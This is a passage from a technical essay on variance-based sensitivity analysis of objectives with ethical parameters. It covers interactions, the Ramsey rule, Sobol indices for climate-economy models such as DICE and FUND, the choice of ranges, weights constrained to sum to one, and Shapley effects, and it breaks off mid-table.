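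Some sensitivity measures don't depend on the choice of scale. One, due to Emanuele Borgonovo, compares the output's whole probability distribution before and after a parameter becomes known, and increasing transformations of the output don't change the result. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, warn that measures without this property can lead to misleading deductions when an analyst estimates them on transformed data. This property is a drawback for an expected-value agent, because a measure that gives the same answer for V and log V ignores differences in size that the agent cares about.

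### Thresholds, caps and minimums

Besides multiplication, interactions can arise when an objective counts a good only up to a ceiling, scores a plan by its worst-off party, or passes every plan that reaches a threshold. The table compares these rules for two independent parameters, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Rule | First parameter | Second parameter | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
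| Sum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Product | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sum, capped at 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 if the sum exceeds 1, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The figures for the smaller of the two follow from exact formulas in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016). The paper covers the Choquet integral, which combines criteria so that the importance of one can depend on how well a plan does on the others. In its simpler versions, the integral is a weighted sum plus terms that take the smaller of two scores. In such a term, each parameter alone contributes 1/45 to the variance, and the interaction contributes 1/90.

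When the sum of the two parameters is capped at 1, their interaction accounts for 20% of the variance. Half of all combinations reach the cap, and beyond it, raising either parameter doesn't change the result. Replacing the cap with a pass mark produces a larger interaction, which matters for objectives that end in a yes-or-no choice.

Increasing transformations can't remove the interactions in the last three rows, because a parameter in those rules has no effect in part of the space and a positive effect elsewhere, whatever the scale. Hard constraints work the same way. If a self-driving car's planner rejects every trajectory that passes within a metre of a cyclist, the weight on progress affects only the choice among the remaining trajectories. If only one remains, the weight has no effect.

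### One parameter with two jobs

In the 100-year example, w and ρ are independent. Climate economists often derive both discounting and the weights of different people from a single parameter. The link is the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who published on optimal saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate for consumption, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, δ, is the rate at which welfare itself loses value because it comes later. The parameter η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. With η = 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. With η = 1, losing $10 out of $100 is as bad as losing $1,000 out of $10,000 (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026, *Normative aspects in modeling the urgency of climate policy*).

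Under the standard utility function, an extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to someone who consumes c. If consumption grows at rate g for t years, it becomes exp(gt) times as large, so the value of an extra dollar is multiplied by exp(−ηgt). Pure time preference multiplies it by a further exp(−δt). The product is exp(−(δ + ηg)t), which is discounting at the rule's rate, r = δ + ηg. The rule is exact for continuous growth and a close approximation for yearly steps.

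The same utility function sets equity weights, which make a dollar count for more when it goes to someone poorer. If a reference person consumes c* and another person consumes c, the equity weight is (c*/c)^η. Raising η therefore increases the weight of poor people and, in a growing economy, reduces the weight of future people. Both effects apply to damage that poor people will suffer in the future.

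Suppose someone loses one dollar 100 years from now, with δ = 1% and g = 2%. The victim's region consumes a tenth as much as the reference person's region, and both regions grow at the same rate.

| η | Discount rate r | Discount factor | Equity weight | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.050 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.0067 | 100 | 0.67 |

Doubling η cuts the discount factor to about a seventh of its value and multiplies the equity weight by ten, so the loss counts for about a third more. This is because the victim, after a century of growth, still consumes only 74% as much as the reference person today. If the poorer region started at a quarter of the reference region's consumption, the victim would consume 1.85 times as much as today's reference person, and doubling η would lower the combined weight from 0.20 to 0.11.

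The economist Thomas Schelling conjectured that properly accounting for inequality could reverse the effect that the Ramsey rule suggests for η. *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* addresses this conjecture by computing carbon prices under many combinations of the disputed assumptions. The arithmetic above shows how this reversal can happen. When Anthoff and Tol assumed no income differences, a higher η lowered the expected cost of carbon throughout their grid. They note that η also affects the treatment of risk, which makes changes in η harder to interpret.

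Suppose an analyst overlooks the link and varies the equity weight and the discount rate independently. The analysis would then include an equity weight of 100 with a discount rate of 3%, for a combined weight of 5.0, and an equity weight of 10 with a rate of 5%, for a combined weight of 0.07. When a single η of 1 or 2 sets both, the combined weight is 0.50 or 0.67. Treating the two as independent therefore turns a much smaller disagreement into a more than seventyfold range, and the calculation attributes the extra variance to the equity weight and the discount rate. Using η itself as the input avoids this.

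Taking logarithms still leaves an interaction between η and the growth rate g, because the direction of η's effect depends on g. For example, suppose the starting gap between the regions is a factor of 7.4, η is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 3, and g anywhere from 1% to 3%. Growth of 2% then makes the future victim as rich as today's reference person. A higher η raises the combined weight if growth is slower than that and lowers it if growth is faster. These effects cancel on average in the logarithm of the combined weight, so η has a first-order index of zero but a total-order index of 0.15.

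Economists disagree about whether the same η should apply to inequality over time and inequality between people living at the same time. Some argue that people at different times deserve the same treatment as people in different places, which favours a single η. *Modified Ramsey Discounting for Climate Change* points out that the usual rule describes one agent moving money between two dates, whereas climate policy also moves money between agents. Venmans and Groom, in *Social discounting, inequality aversion and the environment*, estimated aversion to the two kinds of inequality separately. Average aversion was 2.9 for inequality between people living at the same time. For inequality over time, it was 2.0 when environmental quality was falling and 1.4 when it was rising. They conclude that these results don't fit a single Ramsey rule.

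Most climate economists use η for discounting and leave out equity weights. In a database of 515 studies, Zito Guerriero and colleagues found equity weights in almost 40% of those published from 2000 to 2005, but in fewer than 5% of those from 2020 to 2025. An analyst who thinks discounting and equity weighting are separate can give each its own parameter and Sobol index. If η does both, its index may be small even when it has two large effects in opposite directions.

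### Plots that show what the index leaves out

An interaction index can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether raising one parameter strengthens or weakens the effect of the other. An objective equal to the smaller of two parameters has the same indices as one equal to the larger: 0.40 for each parameter and 0.20 for their interaction. But raising one parameter increases the first objective more when the other parameter is high, and the second more when it is low. Grabisch and Labreuche compare the Sobol index with an older interaction index from decision theory that keeps the sign.

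The index doesn't show where in the parameter space the interaction occurs. In the 100-year example, 59% of the interaction variance comes from discount rates below 0.5%, which make up only a sixth of the range. It also doesn't identify the cause of the interaction, since a capped sum and the smaller of two parameters have identical indices for different reasons.

Plots of conditional means can show most of this information. The simplest is the curve of slice means from a scatterplot, which machine learning researchers call a partial dependence plot when the parameters are independent. It shows the direction and shape of a parameter's separate effect but not its interactions with other parameters.

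An analyst can see an interaction by plotting the average output against one parameter at several fixed values of the other. For V against w at T = 100, the plots are straight lines from the origin, with slopes of 1.00 at ρ = 0%, 0.22 at 1.5% and 0.05 at 3%. Parallel lines would mean no interaction, but these fan out, which shows that the moral weight matters most at low discount rates. A bend at a fixed output level would suggest a cap, and a jump would suggest a threshold. Lines that slope in opposite directions would show that the effect of one parameter changes sign depending on the other. On a logarithmic scale, the lines for V become parallel curves.

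A contour map of the interaction term alone is more precise. On the map for V, the extremes lie at ρ = 0%. But each pair of parameters needs its own map, so ten parameters need 45. In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) also find a related kind of two-parameter plot hard to interpret.

The method is meant to identify the form of an interaction automatically. It divides the range of one parameter into intervals, measures how steeply the output changes within each, and fits curves showing how that steepness depends on the other parameters. If a curve is the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in the first parameter. If the curve keeps its shape but changes in scale, the interaction is a product of two separate functions.

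V passes both tests. Its derivative with respect to w is exp(−ρT), which depends on ρ but not on w. Its derivative with respect to ρ is −T·w·exp(−ρT), a straight line in w that gets flatter as ρ rises. In simulations, Heiß and colleagues found that the method worked for interactions between two inputs but had trouble with interactions among three or more and with strongly correlated inputs.

Plots of pairs of variables can mislead in that last case too. *Function Trees* (2024) notes that a higher-order interaction can make the form of a lower-order one depend on other variables. If the delay T were also uncertain, a plot of V against w for different discount rates would average over all values of T. The lines would be almost parallel for benefits ten years away and fan out widely for benefits 500 years away, so the averaged plot would match neither.

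## What climate-economy models show about ethical parameters

The best-studied real objectives with ethical parameters come from climate economics. Integrated assessment models link a simple economy to a simple climate, and several search for the policy that maximizes an explicit measure of welfare. That measure depends on both ethical parameters from the Ramsey rule. δ is the pure rate of time preference, and η sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

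The best known of these models is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus has developed since the early 1990s. It treats the world as one economy in which capital and labour produce output. Production releases carbon, which builds up in the air and oceans and raises the temperature. Warming destroys a share of output that grows roughly with the square of the temperature increase. With the damage coefficient from Nordhaus's 2017 version, 3°C of warming destroys about 2% of output and 6°C about 8%. The remaining output pays for consumption, investment and emission cuts. DICE converts consumption per person into utility, multiplies it by population, discounts it at δ and adds up all the periods. A solver searches for the investment and emission cuts that maximize this total. The solution also gives the social cost of carbon, which is the damage,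 in today's dollars, from one extra tonne of emissions.

Nordhaus's 2007 version sets δ at 1.5% and η at 2. The Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report on climate economics for the British government, used 0.1% and 1. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the Ramsey rule gives discount rates of 5.5% for Nordhaus and 2.1% for Stern. A million dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $4,100 today at Nordhaus's rate and $122,000 at Stern's, a thirtyfold difference. The ranges tested in the studies below can be compared with these two sets of values, because an analysis that uses much narrower ranges can't show how much the ethical disagreement matters.

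### Sobol indices for DICE

*Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models* (Butler, Reed and colleagues, 2014) applied Sobol's decomposition to DICE under three climate policies. Reed's talk on the same project, *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model*, described the design and gave results for four policies. The team took each policy's emission cuts from DICE's solver, kept them fixed, and varied 31 inputs over more than eight million combinations. One output was the present value of climate damage plus the cost of cutting emissions. Each cell below gives an input's first-order index, then its total-order index.

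| Input | Business as usual | Optimal policy | Limit of doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the damage function | 0.11, 0.59 | 0.11, 0.45 | 0.10, 0.34 |
| Climate sensitivity | 0.08, 0.46 | 0.11, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.38 |
| Savings rate | 0.06, 0.38 | 0.13, 0.41 | 0.21, 0.44 |

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂.

Interactions dominate under business as usual. Reed lists six inputs for that policy, and their first-order indices sum to only 0.33 while their total-order indices sum to 2.10. The mean dimension is therefore at least 2.1, compared with 1.18 for the moral weight and discount rate in the 100-year example. The model is closer to additive under a strict policy. With a 2°C limit, the savings rate has a first-order index of 0.34 and a total-order index of 0.48, and the price of carbon-free energy becomes one of the leading inputs, with a first-order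 index of 0.09 and a total-order index of 0.14. A likely reason is that unchecked damage depends on a series of factors that multiply each other, from economic growth to the damage exponent, and deep emission cuts interrupt that series early.

The results also change over time. For climate damage, the same inputs matter after 50 years and after 200, but their interactions grow. For the cost of cutting emissions, the leading inputs change.

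Under the doubled-CO₂ limit, DICE with default inputs put total costs a century from now at 3.6% of consumption, well below the median of 6.8% over all combinations. Only 14% of combinations gave lower costs than the default.

These results don't measure the importance of δ or η. Reed's team set the emission cuts and the savings rate directly, and discounted costs with the model's return on capital instead of the rate of time preference. Neither parameter enters that calculation, so both would have a total-order index of zero for costs over any range. The closest substitute is the savings rate. In ordinary DICE, the solver sets this rate, and a lower δ raises it. Its large index suggests that time preference could matter a good deal through saving, but people also save for other reasons.

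### Ethical parameters that a shortlist left out

Butler and colleagues warned against letting experts shorten the list of inputs before the analysis starts. Nordhaus had shortened his own list for DICE in 1994, using one-at-a-time tests to pick eight inputs: productivity growth, the rate of decarbonization, climate sensitivity, a damage coefficient, the price of carbon-free energy, the population limit, a carbon-cycle coefficient and the supply of fossil fuel. The list doesn't include δ, η or the damage exponent, which ranks first in Reed's table under business as usual.

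Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling*, checked how much the shortlist had missed. They ran DICE 10,000 times, giving every input a random value in each run, and calculated the sensitivities from the results. They wanted to show that an ordinary Monte Carlo sample like this already contains the information needed for a sensitivity analysis.

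With Nordhaus's eight inputs and his distributions for them, interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for 42% of the variance of the social cost of carbon and 61% of the variance of emissions in 2105. Nordhaus's own sweep could not detect these interactions, and its results depended heavily on the step size. Raising productivity growth by four standard deviations increased emissions in 2105 from 19 to 104, but raising it by six increased them only to 25.

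Anderson and colleagues then varied all the inputs of DICE by up to 10% either way, and ranked them with Borgonovo's distribution-based measure.

| Output | Rank of η | Rank of δ | Rank of climate sensitivity | Rank of damage exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 1 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Social cost of carbon, 2005 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Optimal carbon tax, 2015 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Emissions, 2105 | 11 | 15 | 7 | 1 |
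| Temperature, 2105 | 19 | 29 | 2 | 8 |

η has more influence on the social cost of carbon than seven of Nordhaus's eight inputs, and δ has more than six of them. Because the shortlist left both out, two of the ten most influential inputs were fixed at their defaults.

Anderson and colleagues treat η's first place for total utility as key support for the view that the components of the discount rate are of primary importance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because η also changes the scale on which the model measures utility. The utility of consuming c is c^(1−η)/(1−η). For c = 10, this is −0.198 when η is 1.8 and −0.053 when η is 2.2, although consumption is the same. An input that rescales the output will rank near the top whatever the climate does. The social cost of carbon avoids this problem because it is in dollars, so η's fourth place for that output is more informative.

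Fourth place may still be too low. Varying the parameters by 10% either way takes δ from 1.35% to 1.65% and η from 1.8 to 2.2, ranges that fall far short of Stern's values. With growth of 2%, the discount rate then varies between 4.95% and 6.05%, which changes the value of damage a century away by a factor of three rather than thirty. Anderson and colleagues call the width arbitrary and report consistent results for 5% and 20%, but even 20% doesn't come close to Stern's values. Equal percentage ranges measure how strongly the output responds to each input, but not how much people disagree about the input's value, which is the larger part of the problem for δ.

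The narrow ranges also explain why η ranks above δ. A 10% change in η moves the discount rate by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for a 10% change in δ.

### How ethics changes which physical facts matter

Anthoff and Tol fixed the ethical parameters δ and η, drew the physical and economic parameters at random, and repeated this for other values of δ and η. Their model, FUND, divides the world into 16 regions, runs to the year 3000 and has hundreds of uncertain parameters for the effects of warming on things such as farming, health, migration and energy use. The table shows how some of the sampled parameters rank in importance for the social cost of carbon when η is 1.5.

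| Parameter | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast demand for cooling rises with temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Climate sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Migration, small island states to sub-Saharan Africa | 4 | 5 | 47 |
| Migration, North Africa to the United States | 7 | 11 | 542 |
| Extra crop growth from CO₂, Southeast Asia | 579 | 145 | 2 |

The sea keeps rising for centuries, so migration matters most to a planner who hardly discounts. Crop growth matters most to a planner who discounts heavily, because the benefit of CO₂ to crops levels off and farming makes up a shrinking part of the economy. In a Sobol analysis, these dependencies are interactions between ethical and physical parameters. A research agency that wanted to narrow the range for the social cost of carbon would therefore have to take a position on δ before choosing whether to study migration or crop growth.

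The top of this ranking is more reliable than the bottom. Anthoff and Tol ranked the parameters by standardized regression coefficients, which come from a linear fit and miss interactions among the sampled parameters. In their central case, no coefficient exceeds about 0.12. For independent inputs, the squared coefficient is the share of variance that the linear fit attributes to a parameter, so even the top-ranked parameter accounts for less than 1.5%. The difference between 145th and 579th place is probably noise. The rise of crop growth in Southeast Asia to second place is too large to dismiss as noise, and it has a clear economic explanation.

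FUND's regional damages can also be equity-weighted. With δ at 1% and η at 1.5, they total $1,344 per tonne of carbon without weights and $9,974 with weights relative to average world consumption. Depending on which region is the reference, the weighted total ranges from $212 for sub-Saharan Africa to $148,621 for Japan and South Korea. Anthoff and Tol warn against reading much into the absolute amounts. Once η is fixed, changing the reference region only changes which region's dollars are used to measure the same harm, so the 700-fold spread does not reflect moral disagreement. An analyst who sampled the reference region as if it were another ethical parameter would probably find that it affected the result far more than any other input.

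### Two recent analyses

*Global sensitivity analysis of integrated assessment models with multivariate outputs* (Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2025) studies RICE50+, an open-source model with many correlated inputs. It uses indices based on optimal transport, which can treat several outputs together, to explain whole emissions pathways instead of a single number. In cost-benefit runs, the emission intensity of the economy and the cost of cutting emissions mattered most, with or without international cooperation. In runs that kept warming below 2°C, climate sensitivity mattered most, followed by projected carbon intensity.

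Chiani and colleagues name no preference parameter among the leading drivers. This would suggest that ethics matters less only if the preference parameters had ranges as wide as the technical ones. A fixed temperature limit also reduces the influence of the discount rate, because the limit largely determines total emissions and discounting mainly affects when the cuts happen.

Friedl, Kübler and colleagues (2023), in *Deep uncertainty quantification*, varied the planner's preferences. They extended DICE with random temperature shocks and a planner who learns about climate sensitivity from observed temperatures. Solving such a model once can require a supercomputer, so they trained surrogates that reproduce its results on a laptop. In DICE, η sets both the planner's aversion to risk and the willingness to shift consumption between periods. Their model uses a separate parameter for each.

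Friedl and colleagues varied six parameters independently and calculated first-order Sobol indices for the social cost of carbon in 2020, 2050 and 2100. They also calculated Shapley values, which divide the variance of each interaction equally among the parameters involved. The planner's initial belief about climate sensitivity ranked first on both measures and the damage coefficient ranked second, with or without learning. The social cost of carbon fell with δ and rose with the willingness to shift consumption, while risk aversion had no visible effect on it. They describe these results as preliminary.

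Science appears to matter more than ethics here largely because of the ranges used. The damage coefficient varies fourfold. The initial belief about climate sensitivity runs from 2.2°C to 4.4°C, which roughly quadruples eventual damage when damage grows with the square of temperature. But δ runs only from 1% to 2%, which changes the value of damage a century away by a factor of 2.7. Extending the range down to Stern's 0.1% would raise the factor to 6.7. Friedl and colleagues also left out values around 1 for the willingness to shift consumption, because the computation becomes unstable there. A willingness of 1 corresponds to η = 1, Stern's value.

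### The dispute over the Stern Review

The Stern Review called for strong and early emission cuts, and critics objected that this conclusion resulted from its low discount rate. Both sides then used sensitivity analysis to support their case. Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres responded in 2010 with "Sensitivity Analysis Didn't Help". According to Anderson and colleagues, the paper criticized both Stern and Nordhaus and concluded that neither side's sensitivity analysis supported its conclusions. Such tests vary one parameter at a time, and Friedl and colleagues summarize the objection to them as a lack of structure and a heavy dependence on the starting values.

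Anthoff and Tol's estimates of the social cost of carbon, in dollars per tonne of carbon, show how serious that dependence can be.

| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1% | 771 | 285 | 114 |
| δ = 1% | 168 | 69 | 29 |
| δ = 3% | 10 | 3 | −1 |

Raising δ from 0.1% to 3% lowers the estimate by $762 if η is 1, but by $115 if η is 2. An analyst could therefore make time preference look decisive by varying δ at η = 1, or less important by varying it at η = 2, without making an arithmetical mistake. Saltelli and d'Hombres thus have a strong case on method.

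Even a global sensitivity analysis with wide enough ranges would not have ended the dispute. It would have confirmed that the case for early emissions cuts depends heavily on discounting, which both sides already knew. They disagreed about which discount rate was right, and a variance decomposition can't determine that.

According to Anderson and colleagues, the Review holds that a low discount rate and strong equity between generations are the correct basis for policy. Someone who agrees can reply that δ is an ethical choice and doesn't belong in a random sample. Climate sensitivity has a true value that scientists haven't pinned down, so a probability distribution can express what they know. Someone who thinks a person's welfare shouldn't count for less because of their birth date is making a moral judgment rather than an estimate. Averaging that view with its opposite also gives a result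 that neither side would accept. At η = 1, the midpoint between the estimates for δ = 0.1% and δ = 3% is about $390, which is far too low for one side and far too high for the other.

I find this reply convincing against averaging, but analysts still need to show how much the answer depends on δ. A government that reads the Review may not share its ethics, and needs to know how the results would change under different values. The reply also assumes that everyone regards δ as an ethical choice, but Nordhaus chose his values so that the Ramsey rule would match market returns on capital. On his approach the discount rate is something to measure, and sampling it is reasonable because measurements have errors and market returns aren't stable over long periods.

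### Sampling ethical parameters or comparing them as scenarios

Sobol indices can also summarize a table of scenarios, so sampling and scenarios are less opposed than the dispute suggests. If each of the nine estimates above has equal weight, δ alone accounts for 50% of the variance, η alone for 24%, and their interaction for the remaining 26%. The total-order indices are 0.76 for δ and 0.50 for η. These figures reflect only disagreement about the ethical parameters, because Anthoff and Tol had already averaged over the physical parameters in each cell.

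Read this way, the equal weights can give each ethical position the same standing in the comparison without being probabilities that it is true. The weights still affect the result, and the corner with δ = 0.1% and η = 1 contributes 76% of the variance by itself. Removing the row for δ = 0.1% reduces the standard deviation from $233 to $59 but hardly changes the shares, which become 51%, 28% and 21%. The shares therefore don't show that most of the disagreement has gone. In an analysis that also varied the climate, removing the row would make the share for ethics much smaller.

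Pooling ethical and physical parameters in one sample also skews the ranking of the physical parameters. Runs with a low δ produce the largest social costs of carbon and therefore most of the variance, so the pooled ranking mostly reflects what matters to a planner who hardly discounts. Someone who favours a δ of 3% would learn little from it about how much crop growth in Southeast Asia matters. Anthoff and Tol avoid this by ranking the physical parameters separately for each ethical position.

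Separate rankings suit a dispute between people who have each made up their minds. A single decision-maker who is unsure about δ can instead use her degrees of confidence in its possible values as the input distribution. The first-order index is then the share of the output's variance she could expect to remove by settling on a value of δ. She would still need an output that means the same thing when the ethical parameters change, such as a cost in dollars, because the scale of total utility changes with η.

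## Choosing the ranges, and weights that must sum to one

Sobol indices depend on how wide a range the analyst gives each uncertain input, as well as on the objective. In the 100-year example, V = w·exp(−100ρ), suppose the range of the discount rate ρ is narrowed from 0–3% to 1–2%, while the moral weight w remains uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. The first-order index of w rises from 0.28 to 0.75, and that of ρ falls from 0.54 to 0.19, even though the formula is the same.

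The variance that the moral weight causes by itself falls from 0.0084 to 0.0045, because the largest values of V came from discount rates near zero, which the committee has ruled out. Its share rises only because the total variance falls proportionally more, from 0.0303 to 0.0060. Two analysts who agree about how an objective works may therefore report very different shares because they chose different ranges.

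| Range of w | Range of ρ | S_w | S_ρ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0% to 3% | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 0 to 1 | 1% to 2% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0 to 1 | 0% to 3%, most likely 1.5% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.1% to 1.5% | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 1.05% to 1.95% | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The third row keeps the original end points but uses a triangular distribution, which makes rates near the middle more likely. This change alone brings the two shares close together. However, moving the range for ρ without changing its width doesn't affect the indices. A range of 4–5% gives the same indices as 1–2%, because adding three percentage points to every discount rate multiplies every V by the same number.

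### Where the ranges come from

Choosing the ranges probably deserves more effort than choosing the method. In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) applied seven methods to three environmental simulators. The methods generally ranked the parameters similarly, and the team singled out setting the parameter ranges as particularly critical.

Ranges can come from expert elicitation, which means asking informed people for values. For weights, this is often done by budget allocation, in which each expert distributes, say, 100 tokens among the goods in the objective. The spread between experts can serve as the input distribution. Averaging their allocations first would discard the disagreement that the analysis is supposed to measure.

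Newman and colleagues consulted repeatedly with the scientists who used the simulators, and those scientists reconsidered which parameters to include after seeing the first results. This is sensible for a river model, since the scientists know how rivers behave. It is riskier for an ethical objective, because anyone who dislikes a result can narrow the range of the parameter that produced it. Recording the ranges before calculating any indices would guard against this.

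A range based on published disagreement is easier for outsiders to check. The fourth row of the table runs from the rate of pure time preference in the Stern Review (0.1%) to the rate in Nordhaus's 2007 model (1.5%). But this range excludes views outside it, including those of people who reject discounting welfare altogether. Counting publications to get probabilities favours positions whose supporters write more papers.

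Many analysts avoid the question by giving every parameter the same percentage band around its default. The last row of the table does this with bands of 30% around w = 0.5 and ρ = 1.5%. The result depends heavily on the default discount rate. With a default of 0.5%, the same band gives ρ a first-order index of 0.20, and with a default of 5% it gives 0.93. With a default of 0%, the band has no width, so the analysis would allow no uncertainty about ρ and the index would be zero, even though a zero rate is the most disputed ethical position on discounting.

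Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, similarly criticize a popular chart that changes all inputs by equal percentages, which they say rarely reflects realistic situations. Equal percentage ranges can also include impossible values. A 10% range around a reinforcement-learning discount factor of 0.99 extends past 1, where later rewards would count for more than earlier ones.

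### Repeating the analysis under rival distributions

When no single range is clearly right, an analyst can repeat the analysis under several ranges and report which conclusions hold under all of them. *Robust global sensitivity analysis under deep uncertainty via scenario analysis* (2016) did this and combined the results into "robust sensitivity indicators".

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, found a way to test how much Sobol indices depend on the chosen input distributions without running the model again. They calculate the indices once, then search for the change in the input distributions that would move a chosen index most. They calculate the new indices by reweighting the existing runs, giving more weight to runs whose parameter values are more probable under the altered distribution.

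One study tested different input distributions on a model of a spreading contaminant with nine inputs, each given a 30% band. Source strength had the highest total-order index. Under one altered set of distributions it was far ahead of the other inputs, but under another it ranked fifth. Three inputs had little influence under all the distributions tested. A finding that a parameter has little influence can therefore be more reliable than a finding about which parameter has the most.

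Hart and Gremaud also tested a formula with a term of the same form as V, in which one input multiplies a decaying exponential of another. The multiplier's total-order index was highest when the exponent was concentrated near zero, as expected from the effect of low discount rates on the moral weight.

Reweighting cannot show what happens at values nobody sampled. The method therefore works best with wide initial ranges, and Hart and Gremaud suggest sampling values near the best estimate more often. The reweighted indices are also less precise, because some runs contribute little to them.

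Indices calculated over a wide range, even a well-chosen one, average over positions that individual people may reject. *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) divided a model's input space into smaller regions and found that the rankings inside them often differed from the global ranking. This was true for each of the several methods used to produce the global ranking, which was more reliable where the model's growth rates were low. A committee member who is confident that ρ is below 0.5% has a similar reason to ask for indices calculated on that part of the range.

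### Parameters that depend on one another

All these calculations assume that w and ρ are independent, but people's ethical views are often correlated. Someone who refuses to discount welfare by date of birth may also be reluctant to discount it by species. Suppose w is either 0.1 or 1 and ρ is either 0% or 2%. With all four combinations equally likely, the first-order indices were 0.41 for w and 0.35 for ρ. If instead 40% of people combine the high weight with no discounting, 40% combine the low weight with a 2% rate, and 10% hold each of the other two combinations, the indices rise to 0.72 and 0.70.

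The indices now sum to 1.42, so they can't be shares of a total. Learning someone's moral weight also gives information about her discount rate, and this shared information counts towards both indices.

*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), a companion paper to Hart and Gremaud's, alters the joint distribution of the inputs, which can introduce dependence between them. Hart and Gremaud recommend this method when an analyst suspects dependence. If the inputs are independent, it can make the indices look less robust than they are.

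Weights that must sum to one are always dependent, because raising one means lowering at least one other. The standard decomposition assumes independent inputs, so it fails with three or more such weights. Two weights cause no difficulty because a single number determines both, as in the warehouse controller's reward.

Suppose an objective has weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that sum to one, with every combination equally likely, and the output is the first weight, Y = w₁. Each weight has a variance of 1/18. Knowing w₁ determines Y, so its first-order index is 1. Given w₂, w₁ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − w₂, so its mean is (1 − w₂)/2. The variance of that conditional mean is a quarter of the variance of w₂, so the index of w₂ is 0.25, as is the index of w₃.

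The first-order indices are therefore 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 1.5, even though Y = w₁ doesn't include w₂ or w₃. The total-order indices are worse, because all three are zero, including that of w₁. Any two weights determine the third, so Y has no variance left once two are known. An analyst who followed the usual rule of fixing parameters with a total-order index of zero would fix all three.

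Statisticians have extended the analysis of variance to dependent inputs, but according to *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016), the extension fails when the inputs are confined to a simplex, as non-negative weights that sum to one are. It can also assign an input negative importance.

### Rewriting the weights as independent quantities

One remedy is to build the weights from quantities that can vary independently. An analyst can draw w₁ and then the fraction f of the remainder that goes to w₂, so that w₂ = f(1 − w₁). If f is uniform between 0 and 1 and w₁ keeps its earlier distribution, this reproduces the even spread over all combinations. Because w₁ and f are independent, the ordinary decomposition applies. When Y = w₁, the index is 1 for w₁ and 0 for f.

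The analyst could just as well draw w₂ first and then draw the fraction g of the remainder that goes to w₁. The output is then Y = (1 − w₂)g, and its variance splits into 25% for w₂, 67% for g and 8% for their interaction. The indices change even though the weights and the output have the same distribution as before.

Iooss and Prieur (2017) describe the general form of this procedure in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. For n inputs it has n! versions, one for each ordering. The procedure suits an objective whose designers chose the weights in stages, for instance by first dividing the total between people and animals, then dividing the animals' share among species. Otherwise the order is arbitrary. The index of g measures the effect of a fraction of a remainder, which is hard to explain to anyone who thinks in terms of w₁.

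An objective can sometimes avoid the constraint by measuring every weight relative to a reference good, as V does with w. Each weight can then vary without reducing the others. For a single fixed set of weights, this is harmless because it only multiplies every score by the same number. But when the weights vary, the multiplier differs from run to run, so both the indices and the variance of the scores depend on which good is the reference.

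### Treating the weights as a group

A second remedy is to calculate one index for all the weights together. This index is valid even though the weights depend on one another, as long as the group is independent of the other inputs.

Suppose a plan's score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃, where the weights are spread over all combinations as before and the z's are uncertain amounts of three goods. The amounts are independent of each other and of the weights, and have the same mean and variance. The amounts as a group then account for 67% of the variance in the score, and the interaction between the amounts and the weights accounts for the other 33%. The weights as a group account for none on their own, because shifting weight between goods with the same average amount doesn't change the average score. They would account for some if the average amounts differed.

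The total-order index of the weights as a group is therefore 0.33, which shows that their choice matters but not whether the first weight matters more than the third. Iooss and Prieur consider grouping unsatisfactory because analysts often need indices for individual inputs.

### Shapley effects

Shapley effects give each parameter a share of the variance, and the shares always sum to one. They use a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. Here the participants are the parameters, and the proceeds are the share of the variance they explain.

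For any set u of parameters, let c(u) be the share of the output variance expected to disappear once everything in u is known:

c(u) = Var(E[Y | X_u]) / Var(Y)

The Shapley effect of parameter i is

Shᵢ = Σ [|u|! (d − |u| − 1)! / d!] · [c(u ∪ {i}) − c(u)]

where d is the number of parameters, |u| is the number in the set, and the sum covers every set u that leaves out i. The formula is equivalent to revealing the parameters one after another, recording how much each adds to the explained share, and averaging over all possible orders.

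For Y = w₁, the three weights can be taken in six orders. Knowing w₁ alone or any two weights explains all of the variance in Y, while knowing only w₂ or only w₃ explains 0.25 of it.

| Order revealed | Added by w₁ | Added by w₂ | Added by w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂, w₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁, w₃, w₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
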